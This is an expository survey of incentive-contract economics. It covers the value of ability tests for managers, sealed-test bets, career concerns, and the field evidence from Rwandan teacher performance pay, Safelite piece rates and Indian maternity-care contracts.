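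The value of a perfect test does not fall as λ rises, and it stays at 0.125 from λ = 1 upward. A low reading on a perfect test rules out type H, so the owner can give type L a full commission without paying any rent. The decline in the noisy test's value at high λ therefore comes from the noise.

The value reaches zero because this test has only two possible readings. If readings were normally distributed, the owner would give type L a commission after a low enough reading, however large λ was. Such readings become rarer as λ grows, so the value would shrink toward zero without reaching it.

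Li shows that the peak comes at a fraction of the λ(H − L) at which an uninformed owner stops trying to get effort from type L, and that this fraction depends only on the signal. For the 80% test it is 0.84. When effort is costlier or the owner is more confident that the manager is type H, she stops at a lower λ(H − L), so the peak comes at a lower λ. If she had started out 80% sure of type H at λ = 0.5, the test would have been worth only 0.01.

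Li states the same rise and fall for the spread of ability, H − L, but holds the quality of the signal fixed as the spread changes. Most tests separate people more easily when they differ a lot. With normally distributed readings of a given sensitivity, a very wide spread makes the test almost perfect, so its value approaches that of a perfect test. This weakens his suggestion that an owner facing a very mixed field of candidates might narrow it before studying individuals. The suggestion also has a more basic problem, because an owner wants high profits and a lower value of information doesn't by itself mean lower profits.

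Banker and colleagues also distinguish the value of the signal from its importance, by which they mean how strongly the profit from a manager of a given type responds to the reading. If the likelihood ratio rises slightly, the profit from type H rises at the rate

A²x/((1 − x)c(1 + cRσ²))

because the owner cuts type L's commission and so pays type H less rent. The profit from type L falls at the rate

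q²ℓ(z)/(c(1 + cRσ²))

because he works less. Both rates grow with the square of λ. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2 they quadruple, while the value of the 80% test falls from 0.056 to 0.025.

Value and importance can diverge because the gain on type H and the loss on type L cancel exactly when weighted by the owner's revised belief. They cancel because she has already chosen the best menu for that belief. With a larger λ, she gains more when the reading points the right way and loses more when it points the wrong way. The claim about importance stops holding once a reading is high enough to eliminate type L's commission, because a still higher one doesn't change profit from either type. At λ = 4, both readings in the example are that high.

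### Combining several signals

An owner usually has more than one signal of each candidate's ability, such as a reference, a degree and five years of accounts. If the signals are independent given ability, she can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios, or equivalently by adding the logarithms. Two 80% tests that both give low readings bring even odds down to 1 to 16, while two that disagree leave the odds even.

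A second test can be worth more than the first. At λ = 4 one 80% test is worthless, but two independent ones are together worth 0.045, because two low readings are enough for the owner to give type L a commission. At λ = 0.5 the second test adds only 0.009 to the 0.045 from the first. An owner who stops checking references because the first wouldn't change her offer may be giving up too early.

Adding likelihood ratios requires the owner to work out one for every reading. Li gives a condition under which she can add the readings themselves, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The signals must come from a natural exponential family, a class that includes the normal, Poisson, binomial and gamma distributions. Their joint probability given ability a then has the form

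g_a(z) = exp[a Σp_i z_i − Σd_i(a) + s(z)]

where z_i is the reading on signal i, the d terms depend only on ability and s depends only on the readings. When the owner divides g_H by g_L, s cancels:

ℓ(z) = exp[(H − L) Σp_i z_i − Σ(d_i(H) − d_i(L))]

The readings now appear only in the sum Σp_i z_i, so the owner can keep the sum and discard the separate readings. She should offer the same menu to two candidates with the same sum, even if one has a good degree and poor accounts and the other has the reverse.

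The condition rules out some plausible signals. Suppose yearly profit is normally distributed for each type of manager but varies much more for type H than for type L. Then a very good year and a very bad year are both evidence that the manager is type H, and no fixed weight on the year's profit can capture that.

If the signals are independent, the weight on each is proportional to its sensitivity to ability divided by its variance. Suppose a reference score rises by 2 points for each unit of ability and has a variance of 4, while a profit record rises by 1 point and has a variance of 1. The weights are then proportional to 2/4 and 1/1, so the profit record counts twice as much per point despite being less sensitive. Two years of past earnings with the same sensitivity and variance get equal weights. Li would give less weight to an older year if ability changes over time, and to any year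 in which the candidate had a strong reason to manipulate his accounts.

When two signals share some of their noise, the owner has to adjust the sensitivities. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the sensitivities, v₁ and v₂ the variances and κ the covariance of the two readings given ability. For normal signals the ratio of the weights is

(μ₁ − κμ₂/v₂)/v₁ : (μ₂ − κμ₁/v₁)/v₂

Li's definitions of the adjusted sensitivities swap v₁ and v₂ inside the brackets. This must be a slip, since with his version the ratio would change if the owner measured one signal in cents instead of dollars. The adjustment can make a signal useful even if it is unrelated to ability. If μ₂ is zero and κ is positive, the second signal gets a negative weight, because subtracting it removes noise from the first.

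These rules resemble a 1989 result by Rajiv Banker, Li's coauthor, and Srikant Datar, who studied how to weight several performance measures when only effort is hidden. They also found weights proportional to sensitivity and precision, but in their model the sensitivity is to effort and can depend on how hard the manager is working. For example, a count of client visits may rise quickly with the first few hours of effort and then level off. A firm that wants its manager to work very hard should then put less weight on visits than a firm that is satisfied with moderate effort. Li notes that the weights in such a contract typically depend on the action the firm wants and on the agent's attitude to risk.

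The weights on signals of ability depend only on how those signals are distributed. The manager can't change his ability during the job, so the contract doesn't affect how informative a signal such as his degree is. Two firms with different products, managers and kinds of contract should therefore combine a candidate's signals in the same proportions, provided they define ability the same way. Li expects this to hold best for senior executives with general skills that transfer between firms. He makes an exception for cases where past production is itself the signal.

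The firms would still use the combined score differently. In the software firm, a high reading eliminates type L's commission when λ is 0.5 but would only reduce it if λ were 0.1.

### A bet on the test

In Li's model the manager chooses a contract after the owner has seen the reading, so the owner can use the reading only to decide which contracts to offer. *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988) studies a buyer who contracts with a risk-neutral seller who knows his own costs. After they sign, both see a signal correlated with those costs. Under fairly mild conditions, the buyer does as well as if she had known the costs from the start.

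Suppose the owner of the software firm keeps the result of the 80% test sealed until the manager has chosen his contract. She restores type L's commission to 0.5 and adds a bet to his contract. He receives 0.083 if the reading is low and pays 0.333 if it is high. A type L manager gets a low reading 80% of the time, so he breaks even on average. A type H manager who took this contract would get a high reading 80% of the time and lose 0.25 on average, exactly what he would otherwise gain by posing as type L. If neither manager minds the risk in the bet, the owner can give both the full commission and pay no rent.

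A less accurate test only requires larger payments and charges. If the test were right 51% of the time, the owner would pay type L 6.125 for a low reading and charge him 6.375 for a high one. Any informative test, however noisy, would then be worth as much as a perfect one, and its value would never fall as ability mattered more. This is a serious objection to the results above, because it implies that they depend on when the owner sees the test result.

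*Optimal contracts with public ex post information* gives two conditions, each sufficient on its own. The first is that the signal has at least as many dimensions as the seller's private information. The second is that the probability of one particular signal increases with the seller's cost parameter and is more concave in it than his cost function is. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) shows that a seller can use similar lotteries in an auction, where the bidders' information about one another takes the place of the later signal.

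One reply is that people can't always pay the penalties they incur. Under the 51% test, a type L manager must risk a payment about seven times his outside offer of 0.9. Danau and Vinella, who review this literature, note that the punishments may be too high for an agent with limited liability. Limited liability matters less with a more accurate test, since the 80% test puts only 0.333 at stake. In *Optimal Contracting in Agency with Verifiable Ex Post Information*, Kessler, Lülfesmann and Schmitz study an imperfect later signal when penalties are limited, and find that its effects depend on whether the agent is in the position of a buyer or a seller.

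Limited liability can also make a signal of effort useless. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, point out that if an agent already receives nothing after a bad outcome, an unfavorable signal can't reduce his pay further. So the informativeness principle does not automatically hold in that setting.

The other reply is risk aversion. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) reports Robert's result that full extraction fails under either limited liability or risk aversion. But the owner may still capture most of the rent. In the software firm R is 1, so she has to compensate type L for the risk in the bet. The payments become 0.099 to him and 0.321 from him, and they cost her 0.015 on average if he is type L. Even so, at λ = 0.5 the sealed test is worth 0.086, nearly twice its value of 0.045 if she opens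 it first.

When ability matters more, the bet must be larger and the risk premium grows quickly. At λ = 2, a bet big enough to support the full commission would cost the owner 0.44 if the manager were type L, but his effort is worth only 0.25 to her. She does better with a commission of about 0.22 and a smaller bet, which together make the test worth about 0.06. At λ = 4, the best such combination is worth about 0.02. These figures, also calculated from the model, suggest that Li's conclusion that the value eventually falls still holds with risk aversion, but that his figures understate what a test is worth to an owner who can keep it sealed.

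The owner also has to report the reading in the envelope honestly. If only she sees it, she gains 0.42 by announcing a high reading when it was low. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort (2026), in *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting*, study a buyer who learns the later signal privately and needs a reason to reveal it. One possible remedy is "money burning", in which the parties destroy some of the gains from their trade. For example, the manager's penalty might go to a charity instead of to the owner, who would then gain less by lying.

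The bet also relies on the two types expecting different results from the test. An able manager who has always done badly in examinations would expect a low reading, and so would accept the bet meant for type L. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) question the generality of the auction result on similar grounds. That result requires a bidder's beliefs about the other bidders to reveal his own preferences, and they show that full extraction is no longer the typical case when those beliefs may not reveal them.

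## A worker whose ability nobody knows

The owner now hires a graduate who has never sold anything, and neither of them knows how good the graduate will be at it. This is shared ignorance, in which principal and agent are equally uncertain about the agent's ability. It probably describes a first job better than a chief executive's.

The owner has no sorting problem when neither she nor the worker knows his ability. An experienced manager could gain by lying about his type because he knew it. Two graduates who look the same to the owner know no more about themselves than she does, so they value any contract equally. Both would choose the same contract from a menu, so she may as well offer only that one. A graduate also earns no information rent, because he has no private information. She sets his salary so that the job is worth exactly u to someone of the ability they both expect.

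Ability still affects the contract because it is now a source of risk. If the salesman turns out to be bad at selling, he will earn little commission however hard he works, so his employer has to compensate him in advance for that risk.

### Subtracting ability from pay

Suppose both of them believe that his ability a is normally distributed with mean m and variance σ_a². Output is y = λa + e + ε, as before, and luck ε has variance σ². An ability test gives a reading z = a + η, where the error η has mean zero and variance σ_z² and is unrelated to ability or luck. The owner pays

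w = α + βy + γz

The solution is a derivation from the standard linear model, not a published result. His effort doesn't affect the test, so he still chooses e = β/c, and γ changes only the risk in his pay:

Var(w) = β²(λ²σ_a² + σ²) + 2βγλσ_a² + γ²(σ_a² + σ_z²)

The middle term is there because output and the test both depend on ability. Since γ costs nothing in effort, the owner chooses it to make this variance as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

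γ = −βλσ_a²/(σ_a² + σ_z²)

The weight on the test is negative. Putting it back into the variance leaves β²V, where

V = σ² + λ²σ_a²σ_z²/(σ_a² + σ_z²)

The second part of V is the uncertainty about λa that remains once the reading is known. The rest of the solution is the same as in the basic model, with V in place of σ²:

β = 1/(1 + cRV)

The surplus from effort, which is what his effort produces less its cost and his risk premium, comes to 1/(2c(1 + cRV)).

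Let λ, c, R and all three variances equal 1. Without the test, V is 2, the best commission β is 0.333 and the surplus is 0.167. With the test, V falls to 1.5, β rises to 0.4, γ is −0.2 and the surplus rises to 0.2. If both parties knew the worker's ability exactly, β would be 0.5 and the surplus would be 0.25.

A contract that deducts money for a good test result works like a golf handicap. For each extra point a graduate scores, his ability can be expected to add half a point to output, which earns him 0.2 in commission. The contract deducts 0.2 for that point, so his average pay is the same whatever he scores. The remaining variation in his pay depends more on his effort and less on his talent. The informativeness principle allows for this, and developers do something related when they subtract a baseline from a model's reward.

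The nearest published parallel is pay for relative performance. In a survey, *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, Gibbons (1996) reports that the best contract pays a manager for their own output and subtracts less than that for the average output of similar firms. A study of chief executives at 39 firms found weak evidence of such pay, and a later study of about 1,000 firms found that chief executives' pay follows their firm's share price relative to the market and to its industry. These studies concern luck that firms share, so they are only indirect evidence about deductions for an executive's own ability.

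Unlike the manager, the graduate doesn't know his own ability, so it doesn't matter when the owner opens the envelope with the result. If both see the result before he signs, she lowers his salary by 0.2 for each point and keeps β at 0.4.

The worker's salary depends on whether rival employers see his test reading before he signs. If they do, and bid for him until they make no profit, each point on the test raises his expected output, and so his expected pay, by 0.5. He already gets 0.2 of this through his commission, so his salary rises by the other 0.3. Abler people would then earn more, as they do in the studies of executive pay that Li cites, even though the contract still uses the test to reduce risk. The negative γ applies to a worker whose outside offers don't depend on the test, or who has agreed to stay before he takes it.

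The owner also needs a test that the graduate can't fail on purpose, since he gains 0.2 for each point he drops. If she used this year's sales as next year's reading, he would have a reason to sell less this year. Factory workers on piece rates have long faced a similar problem, the ratchet effect. The firm cuts the rate once it learns that a job is easier than it had thought, so the workers slow down to hide this. Gibbons quotes a summary of many case studies in which employers insisted that they would never cut a rate, but all of them did. He also describes a model by Kanemoto and MacLeod in which output reveals the worker's ability, and competition from other employers makes the worker confident that his firm will match market pay.

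### A worker who doesn't mind risk

If R is zero, the test is worthless to the owner of this firm. She sets β at 1, as in the basic model, and the graduate bears all the uncertainty about his talent, which makes nobody worse off. The surplus is 0.5 with or without the test. She could still put a weight on the test reading and adjust the salary to match, but neither of them would gain.

When the manager knows their own ability but the firm doesn't, by contrast, a test reduces the information rent even if the manager is risk neutral. With even odds and λ at 0.5, the 80% test was worth 0.045 in the software firm. It would be worth 0.091 if R were zero.

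The value of that test falls steadily as R rises. When nobody knows the worker's ability, however, the value in the example starts at zero, rises to 0.036 when R is about 0.6, and then declines to 0.016 at R = 4. It declines because a very risk-averse worker gets such a small commission that there is little risk left for the test to remove.

As ability becomes more important, the value of the test rises and then falls, which is a more familiar effect. With R back at 1, the value peaks at 0.043 when λ is about 1.7 and falls to 0.022 when λ is 4. As in Li's model, a perfect test would not lose value this way. The imperfect test leaves half the variance in ability unexplained, and when λ is high, that half makes any commission too risky.

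### Working for a reputation

People work hard in many jobs that pay no commission, partly because a good year leads to better offers. Economists call this motive career concerns. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, consider it particularly strong in government, where formal incentive schemes are often crude. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that the labor market's attention to reputation would often make incentive contracts unnecessary. Holmstrom (1999) modeled Fama's idea in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, written in 1982, and found that it holds only under narrow conditions.

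A two-period version shows how it works. Let λ be 1. The graduate receives a fixed wage in his first year. At the end of it, other firms see his output, though not his effort, and bid for him until his wage equals what they expect him to produce in his second and last year. He won't work hard in that year, because no later employer will be watching, so they pay only for his expected ability:

second-year wage = (1 − k)m + k(y − e*)

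Here e* is the effort that the firms believe he made in the first year. They deduct it from his output, then average the result with their earlier estimate m. The weight on output is

k = σ_a²/(σ_a² + σ²)

If the variances are equal, so are the precisions, and k is 1/2. An extra unit of effort in the first year then raises his next wage by 1/2. A dollar next year is worth δ to him now, so he increases his effort until its marginal cost, ce, equals δk. If c and δ are both 1, his effort is 1/2.

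The firms know all this and expect an effort of 1/2, so he doesn't deceive them. But he would be worse off if he stopped working. His output would drop by 0.5, the firms would put the drop down to poor ability or bad luck, and his next wage would fall by 0.25, while he would save only 0.125 in effort. Holmstrom likens his position to a rat race.

This works even if the graduate knows nothing about his own ability, as long as he understands that others will judge him by his output and cares about the resulting wage.

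As a career goes on, each new year's output has less effect on employers' estimate of the worker's ability. With equal precisions, the weight on the latest output falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, and effort eventually declines to zero. If ability drifts from year to year, employers never finish learning about it and effort settles at a positive level. If the yearly drift is as variable as the luck in output and δ is 0.9, that level is about 85% of the efficient one. It reaches 100% only if the worker values future wages as much as present ones. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the paper and found that the results were qualitatively unchanged.

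Even with no discounting, Fama's conclusion depends on effort and ability adding separately to output. If output is instead effort multiplied by ability, workers the market thinks able work too hard, and those it thinks less able don't work hard enough.

Concern for his reputation can also make a manager too cautious. Suppose everyone thinks there is an even chance that he is talented, and he can propose a project that succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 20% of the time otherwise. Success would raise the perceived chance that he is talented to 80%, and failure would lower it to 20%. On average his reputation would not change, so if he dislikes risk he prefers to report that he found no project worth funding. The owner would want the project whenever its expected profit was positive.

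### When more information weakens the motive

If the firms also see an ability test that is as precise as a year's output, they average three equally good sources (their earlier estimate, the output and the test), and the weight on output falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The graduate's effort falls with it. If he is risk neutral, the surplus from his effort falls from 0.375 to 0.278. The test is therefore harmful when nobody can write a contract with him, although it had no value to an owner who could.

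Other kinds of information have different effects. In the table all variances, c, R and δ are 1. The third row assumes that everyone can measure and subtract the part of luck that accounts for half its variance, as the owner did earlier with market-wide demand. The log in the last row records the worker's effort with an error of variance 1.

| What people see besides output | Effort under the best one-year contract | Surplus under that contract | Effort from career concerns alone |
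|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| An ability test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Half of the luck | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| A log of effort | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An owner who can write a contract would pay the same for the ability test as for the measure of luck, because each removes the same amount of risk. Without a contract, the test weakens the worker's motive to work hard, while the measure of luck strengthens it by making output a better guide to his ability.

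The log makes the biggest difference to a contract but doesn't affect the worker's career. Other firms want to know how able he is, and they already believe they know how hard he works. If he idled, the log would show a low figure, but they would attribute it to measurement error. Dewatripont and colleagues prove more generally that if a signal adds nothing to the market's estimate of talent once the market knows the output, publishing the signal doesn't change effort.

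They also give a rule for signals that do change the estimate. Publishing such a signal increases effort if, for a given output, harder work moves the signal in the direction the market takes as evidence of talent, and reduces effort if harder work moves it the other way. Publishing an independent test of talent therefore reduces effort, even though effort can't change the score. For a given output, the harder the worker tried, the less of the result is due to talent, so his test score is likely to be lower. The result requires conditions on the distributions, which the normal distribution satisfies.

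Suppose a machine operator enjoys a certain amount of work, and the market judges him by the condition of his machine. He will use the machine less so that people mistake its good condition for skill.

Publishing less detail about performance can motivate people more. In an example from Dewatripont and colleagues, a student's talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and hard work adds one point to her grade. If employers see the exact grade and expect no effort, working improves her prospects only if her talent is 0, because employers would then think it was 1. Her expected gain is 1/3. If employers see only whether she scored at least 1, and expect everyone to work, they value a pass at 2, the average talent. Working raises her chance of a pass from 2/3 to certainty, so her expected gain is 2/3. If the gain she needs to make the effort worthwhile is between 1/3 and 2/3, she works under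 pass or fail but not under exact grades. The example relies on the gap between 1 and 5. When talent and luck both have smooth, single-peaked distributions such as the normal, exact grades produce more effort than pass or fail.

### Commissions over a career

Most managers have both a contract and a reputation to motivate them. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1991; final version 1992) models firms that write a new linear contract each period for a risk-averse worker whose ability nobody knows. The best contract sets the total incentive, which is the commission plus the motive from career concerns. The model predicts that commissions will be largest for people close to retirement, because their reputations no longer motivate them much.

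With two years and every parameter at 1, the second-year commission is 0.4, the same as in the contract with a test, because the first year's output serves as a test of ability. In the first year, the worker's reputation alone gives him an incentive of 0.3. The best total incentive is only 0.2, because low ability would hurt him twice, through his first-year output and through his second-year commission. The first-year commission is therefore −0.1, which means the firm pays him slightly less that year if he produces more. Other parameter values can make this commission positive, but young workers in this model always have smaller commissions than old ones.

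Gibbons and Murphy found support for the prediction in how closely chief executives' pay follows their firms' stock-market performance. Gibbons cites similar evidence on venture capitalists. A later theoretical paper, *Career-risk concerns, information effort, and optimal pay-for-performance sensitivity*, considers managers who can work to influence what others learn about their ability and who dislike swings in their reputation. It finds that reputation may then no longer replace explicit incentives, and may even make stronger ones necessary.

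Data on less senior managers fit the prediction poorly. *On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages* (Camargo, Lange and Pastorino, 2022, revised 2025) uses the personnel records of 5,364 male managers at an American service firm from 1981 to 1988. Bonuses made up about 4% of their pay. That share rose with experience at first and then fell, and the same pattern appears in two national surveys.

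The two findings don't directly contradict each other. Gibbons and Murphy looked at how much a chief executive's pay moves with the stock price. Camargo and colleagues measured the fraction of pay that came as a bonus, which can fall while the commission rate rises if salaries grow faster than bonuses. But a theory in which explicit incentives should become more important until retirement doesn't easily explain why bonuses make up a smaller fraction of pay late in a career.

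Camargo and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which workers also gain skills through effort on the job. A bonus then raises both current output and later skill, and the second benefit shrinks as retirement approaches. They estimate that the effort induced by performance pay accounts for more than 30% of wage growth over a career, even though the bonuses are small. This figure depends on the structure of their model, since nobody observed the managers' effort or skill.

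Their estimates also support the idea behind the negative γ. They find that bonuses are small mainly because workers want insurance against turning out to be less able than hoped, and less because of ordinary luck in output. Without the skill motive, firms and workers would agree to negative performance pay as a hedge.

In the estimated model, wages vary more when workers' productivity is less uncertain from the start, because firms respond with much stronger performance pay. The same is true of the simple contract. The variance of the graduate's pay is 0.222 without the ability test and 0.24 with it, and it would be 0.25 if he and the owner both knew exactly how able he was.

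## Teachers in Rwanda and health workers in India

When output rises after a change in pay, either the same people are working harder or different people are doing the work. Personnel records rarely separate the two, because a new pay scheme can change both who applies for a job and how they do it. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) used an experiment to separate them in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*. They advertised one contract to applicants for teaching jobs in Rwanda, then randomly chose which contract the successful applicants would work under.

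### Two lotteries

The experiment covered 18 labor markets in six districts. Each market consisted of the teaching jobs in one district for one family of subjects, such as mathematics and science. The first lottery assigned seven markets to advertise performance pay, seven a fixed wage and four a mixture of the two. Once the districts had placed their new teachers, the researchers held a second lottery among the 164 schools that had received them, assigning 85 to performance pay and 79 to the fixed wage.

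Leaving aside the mixed markets, the two lotteries produced four groups of new teachers:

| | Applied for a fixed wage | Applied for performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for a fixed wage | Group A | Group B |
| Worked for performance pay | Group C | Group D |

Groups A and B worked for the same pay, so if their pupils learned different amounts and chance can't explain it, the cause must be who applied. Groups A and C answered the same advertisements, so a difference between them must come from how the contract affected teachers on the job. A researcher who could compare only A with D couldn't separate the two effects.

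Both contracts added a bonus to the teacher's salary. The performance-pay contract paid 100,000 Rwandan francs, about $136 or 15% of a year's salary, to the top fifth of upper-primary teachers in each district. The fixed-wage contract paid every teacher 20,000 francs, so the two cost the same on average.

Teachers who had applied for one contract and received the other might have resented it. To prevent this, the researchers gave every new teacher another 80,000 francs for staying until the end of the year. A teacher who had hoped to win 100,000 francs but got the fixed wage could still collect 100,000, and nobody turned down the new contract.

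Half of a teacher's score depended on how much the pupils learned in five subjects. The scoring compared pupils with others who had started at a similar level, so a teacher with a weak class could still win. The other half came from unannounced visits, in which observers recorded whether the teacher was present and had a lesson plan, and how well the teacher taught. The score combined an outcome signal with three action signals and contained no ability signal.

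### Who applied for performance pay

Leaver and colleagues assume, as Li does for managers, that candidates know more about themselves than the employer does. In their model, only the candidate knows how well they can teach and how much they like teaching. Performance pay could therefore attract people who expect to teach well, or people who mainly want the money.

The researchers measured ability in two ways. They had every applicant's final exam score from teacher training college. They also gave each applicant who was hired five minutes to mark a pupil's exam script. To measure motivation, they gave each new teacher 2,000 francs to keep or spend on notebooks and pens for pupils.

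Applicants' exam scores were almost the same in both kinds of market. They averaged 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a shift of more than 0.02 in either direction. On the marking task, teachers who had applied for performance pay scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, but this estimate is much less precise, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.27. The exam scores support Leaver and colleagues' claim that they can rule out even small negative effects on measured skill, but the marking task interval includes a large drop among the people who got the jobs.

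The difference in motivation was clearer. Teachers who had applied for performance pay gave the pupils a share of the money that was 10 percentage points lower, with an interval from 2 to 16 points. The amount a teacher gave poorly predicted how much the pupils went on to learn, although critics of performance pay might expect lower giving to mean harm to pupils.

### How they taught

This table gives the effects on pupils' test scores in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

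| Effect of | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying for performance pay | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Working for performance pay | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |

Leaver and colleagues add the two second-year effects for a total of 0.20, and attribute about four-fifths of it to effort. The evidence for the effort effect is good, but the four-fifths share is much less certain, because the recruitment effect could be zero or nearly as large as the effort effect. The sum also assumes that performance pay has the same effect on people who applied for it and people who didn't. Without that assumption, group D is 0.17 ahead of group A in the second-year estimates.

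Several findings suggest the gain came from effort. Teachers on performance pay were present 8 percentage points more often (2 to 14), although attendance under the fixed wage was already 89%. Observers rated their teaching 0.10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 3 (0.00 to 0.21), though they may have taught better only when observed. They were no more likely to have a lesson plan. Their marking skills didn't improve detectably faster than those of teachers on the fixed wage, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the gain.

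About 80% of new teachers were still in their schools at the start of the second year under both contracts. The estimated difference was zero, with a p-value of 0.94, meaning 94% of random reshuffles of the contracts would have produced a difference at least as large. Performance pay also did not detectably drive out the more skilled or the more generous teachers.

However, the researchers took this count before announcing the first bonuses, so no teacher yet knew that he or she had missed out. They ran a better test at the end of the second year by asking teachers whether they expected to leave. Those on performance pay were 6 percentage points less likely to say yes, but the interval runs from 18 points less likely to 6 points more likely.

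### Piece rates at a glass company

Who did the work seems to have mattered more in the best-known study of piece rates, Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996). The study used monthly records on 3,707 installers at Safelite, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates during 1994 and 1995, paying them about $20 for each windshield, with a guarantee of about $11 an hour.

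His theory explains why such a change should raise workers' average ability. Under an hourly wage, everyone has to meet the same minimum standard and gets the same pay, so the fastest installers have the most to gain by leaving. The guarantee kept the old terms for slow installers, while the piece rate gave fast ones a reason to stay or join.

Lazear found that output per worker rose by about 43% (0.36 on a logarithmic scale). For a given installer, the rise was about 22% (0.20). Lazear reads the logarithmic figures directly as 36% and 20%. A given installer's pay rose by about 10%, so the company kept part of the gain, and its average labor cost per windshield fell from about $44 to $35.

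The workforce also seems to have changed. The most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the others, although the records don't show who quit and who was dismissed. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, yet it hardly changed for any given installer. Lazear concludes that people who often took sick leave had left and that healthier or more motivated people had replaced them.

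Lazear's evidence on new recruits is weaker. Installers who joined after the change fitted 3.00 windshields a day, while earlier recruits fitted 3.17 under the same piece rates. Lazear argues that the newcomers were more able, because their inexperience should have put them further behind. But he estimates the effect of experience by comparing different workers, and he acknowledges that part of the estimate may reflect slow workers leaving. If so, inexperience explains less of the gap, and the newcomers may not have been more able.

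Safelite didn't choose at random whom to switch to piece rates first, so Lazear can't fully separate the effect of piece rates from that of other changes. Comparing each installer with himself removes fixed differences in ability. Because the switch took 18 months, Lazear could also compare installers on piece rates with others still on hourly wages in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company at once, such as bad weather or the new management that had arrived before the switch, but not the effect of anything that reached a branch together with piece rates, such as a better local manager.

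The remaining 0.16 of the rise is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of abler people staying and joining with any tendency to switch the best installers to piece rates first. Lazear raises this possibility, and notes elsewhere that lower-wage areas switched first. Safelite is therefore good evidence that people install more windshields when paid piece rates, but only rough evidence of how much a better workforce contributed.

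The Rwandan scheme also gave people less reason to change jobs. It lasted two years and was worth about 3% of salary on average. Every qualified applicant already had a teaching degree, but Leaver and colleagues note that a permanent scheme might influence who trains as a teacher.

### When to pay for actions

Safelite could pay for results alone cheaply because its computers already counted windshields and most bad work soon showed up as broken glass, which the installer had to replace at his own expense. The Rwandan score rewarded both results and actions, so the experiment can't show which half made teachers work harder.

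Economists call actions "inputs" and results "outputs", as in Maskin and Riley's (1984) *Input versus output incentive schemes*. Lazear and Rosen (1981) argue that paying for inputs is generally better, because it exposes workers to less risk. They make an exception for jobs where workers can slack off unnoticed and close monitoring costs too much.

Paying for actions has another advantage when a manager knows his own ability. The following calculations use the linear models of the earlier sections and aren't published results. Suppose the owner of the software firm pays her manager on a log of his effort, which has an error of variance s², and ignores sales. His ability then has no effect on his pay. Type H gains nothing by posing as type L, so she owes him no rent and can offer both types the same commission, 1/(1 + cRs²). With a 40% chance of type H and the earlier numbers, her expected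 profit is

0.3 + 1/(2(1 + s²))

Her best menu of sales contracts brought in 0.467. The log does better whenever s² is below 2, which is twice the variance of luck in sales (1). She can accept a noisier measure of effort because, with the log, she doesn't have to use the commission to sort managers.

This only works if she knows which actions to reward. In *Different strokes for different folks*, a study of maternity care in India, Mohanan, Miller and colleagues point out that paying for outputs rewards innovation, and that more skilled workers may be better at innovating.

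To see how much better a worker's own methods have to be, suppose a salesman can follow the company's script or do things his own way. A unit of effort brings in 1 with the script and k with his own methods. If the owner can check perfectly that he follows the script, the surplus is 0.5 when c is 1, as in the basic model with visible effort. If she pays on sales, he uses his own methods, and the outcome is y = ke + ε. Repeating the steps for the basic model gives

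β = k²/(k² + cRσ²)

and a surplus of

k⁴/(2c(k² + cRσ²))

With c = R = σ² = 1, this exceeds 0.5 only if k is above 1.27, so the worker's own methods must be at least 27% more productive than the script to justify the risk in his pay. If σ² rises to 4, they must be 60% more productive. The owner should therefore pay for actions when the script is good or luck plays a large part, and for results when the worker knows much more than she does about how to do the job.

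### The Indian experiment

Maternity care has detailed guidelines, and luck affects how each birth turns out, so the calculation above favors paying for actions, except perhaps for very skilled providers. Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, tested the two kinds of contract in India. One rewarded providers for following recommended treatment and the other for their patients' health. The researchers measured and verified both treatment and health. Their main outcome was postpartum hemorrhage, or heavy bleeding after childbirth, which is the largest cause of maternal deaths and the maternity care outcome that depends most on what the provider does.

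The two contracts reduced hemorrhage by similar amounts, but Mohanan and colleagues report that the payments for outcomes were four times as large. On these figures, paying for actions was more cost-effective.

The difference in cost has the direction the model predicts. For a worker with no better method than the script, an effort of 1 in the basic model cost the owner twice as much when she paid for results as when she could see the effort, because she also had to pay for his risk. If σ² were 3 instead of 1, it would cost four times as much instead of twice. But the fourfold difference in India also depends on the rates the researchers set for each contract, so we can't use it to estimate how much risk the providers faced.

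The payments also exclude the cost of checking whether a provider followed the guidelines or whether the mother bled. If checking treatment costs much more than checking health, part of the saving disappears.

The results by skill support the prediction less firmly. When the contract rewarded following guidelines, providers with and without advanced qualifications performed equally well, as one would expect if the guidelines tell everyone to do the same things. Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2017) reported in an early version of the study that better-qualified providers performed better under the outcome contract and used new strategies for delivering care. In the published article, Mohanan and colleagues say only that these providers "may have performed better".

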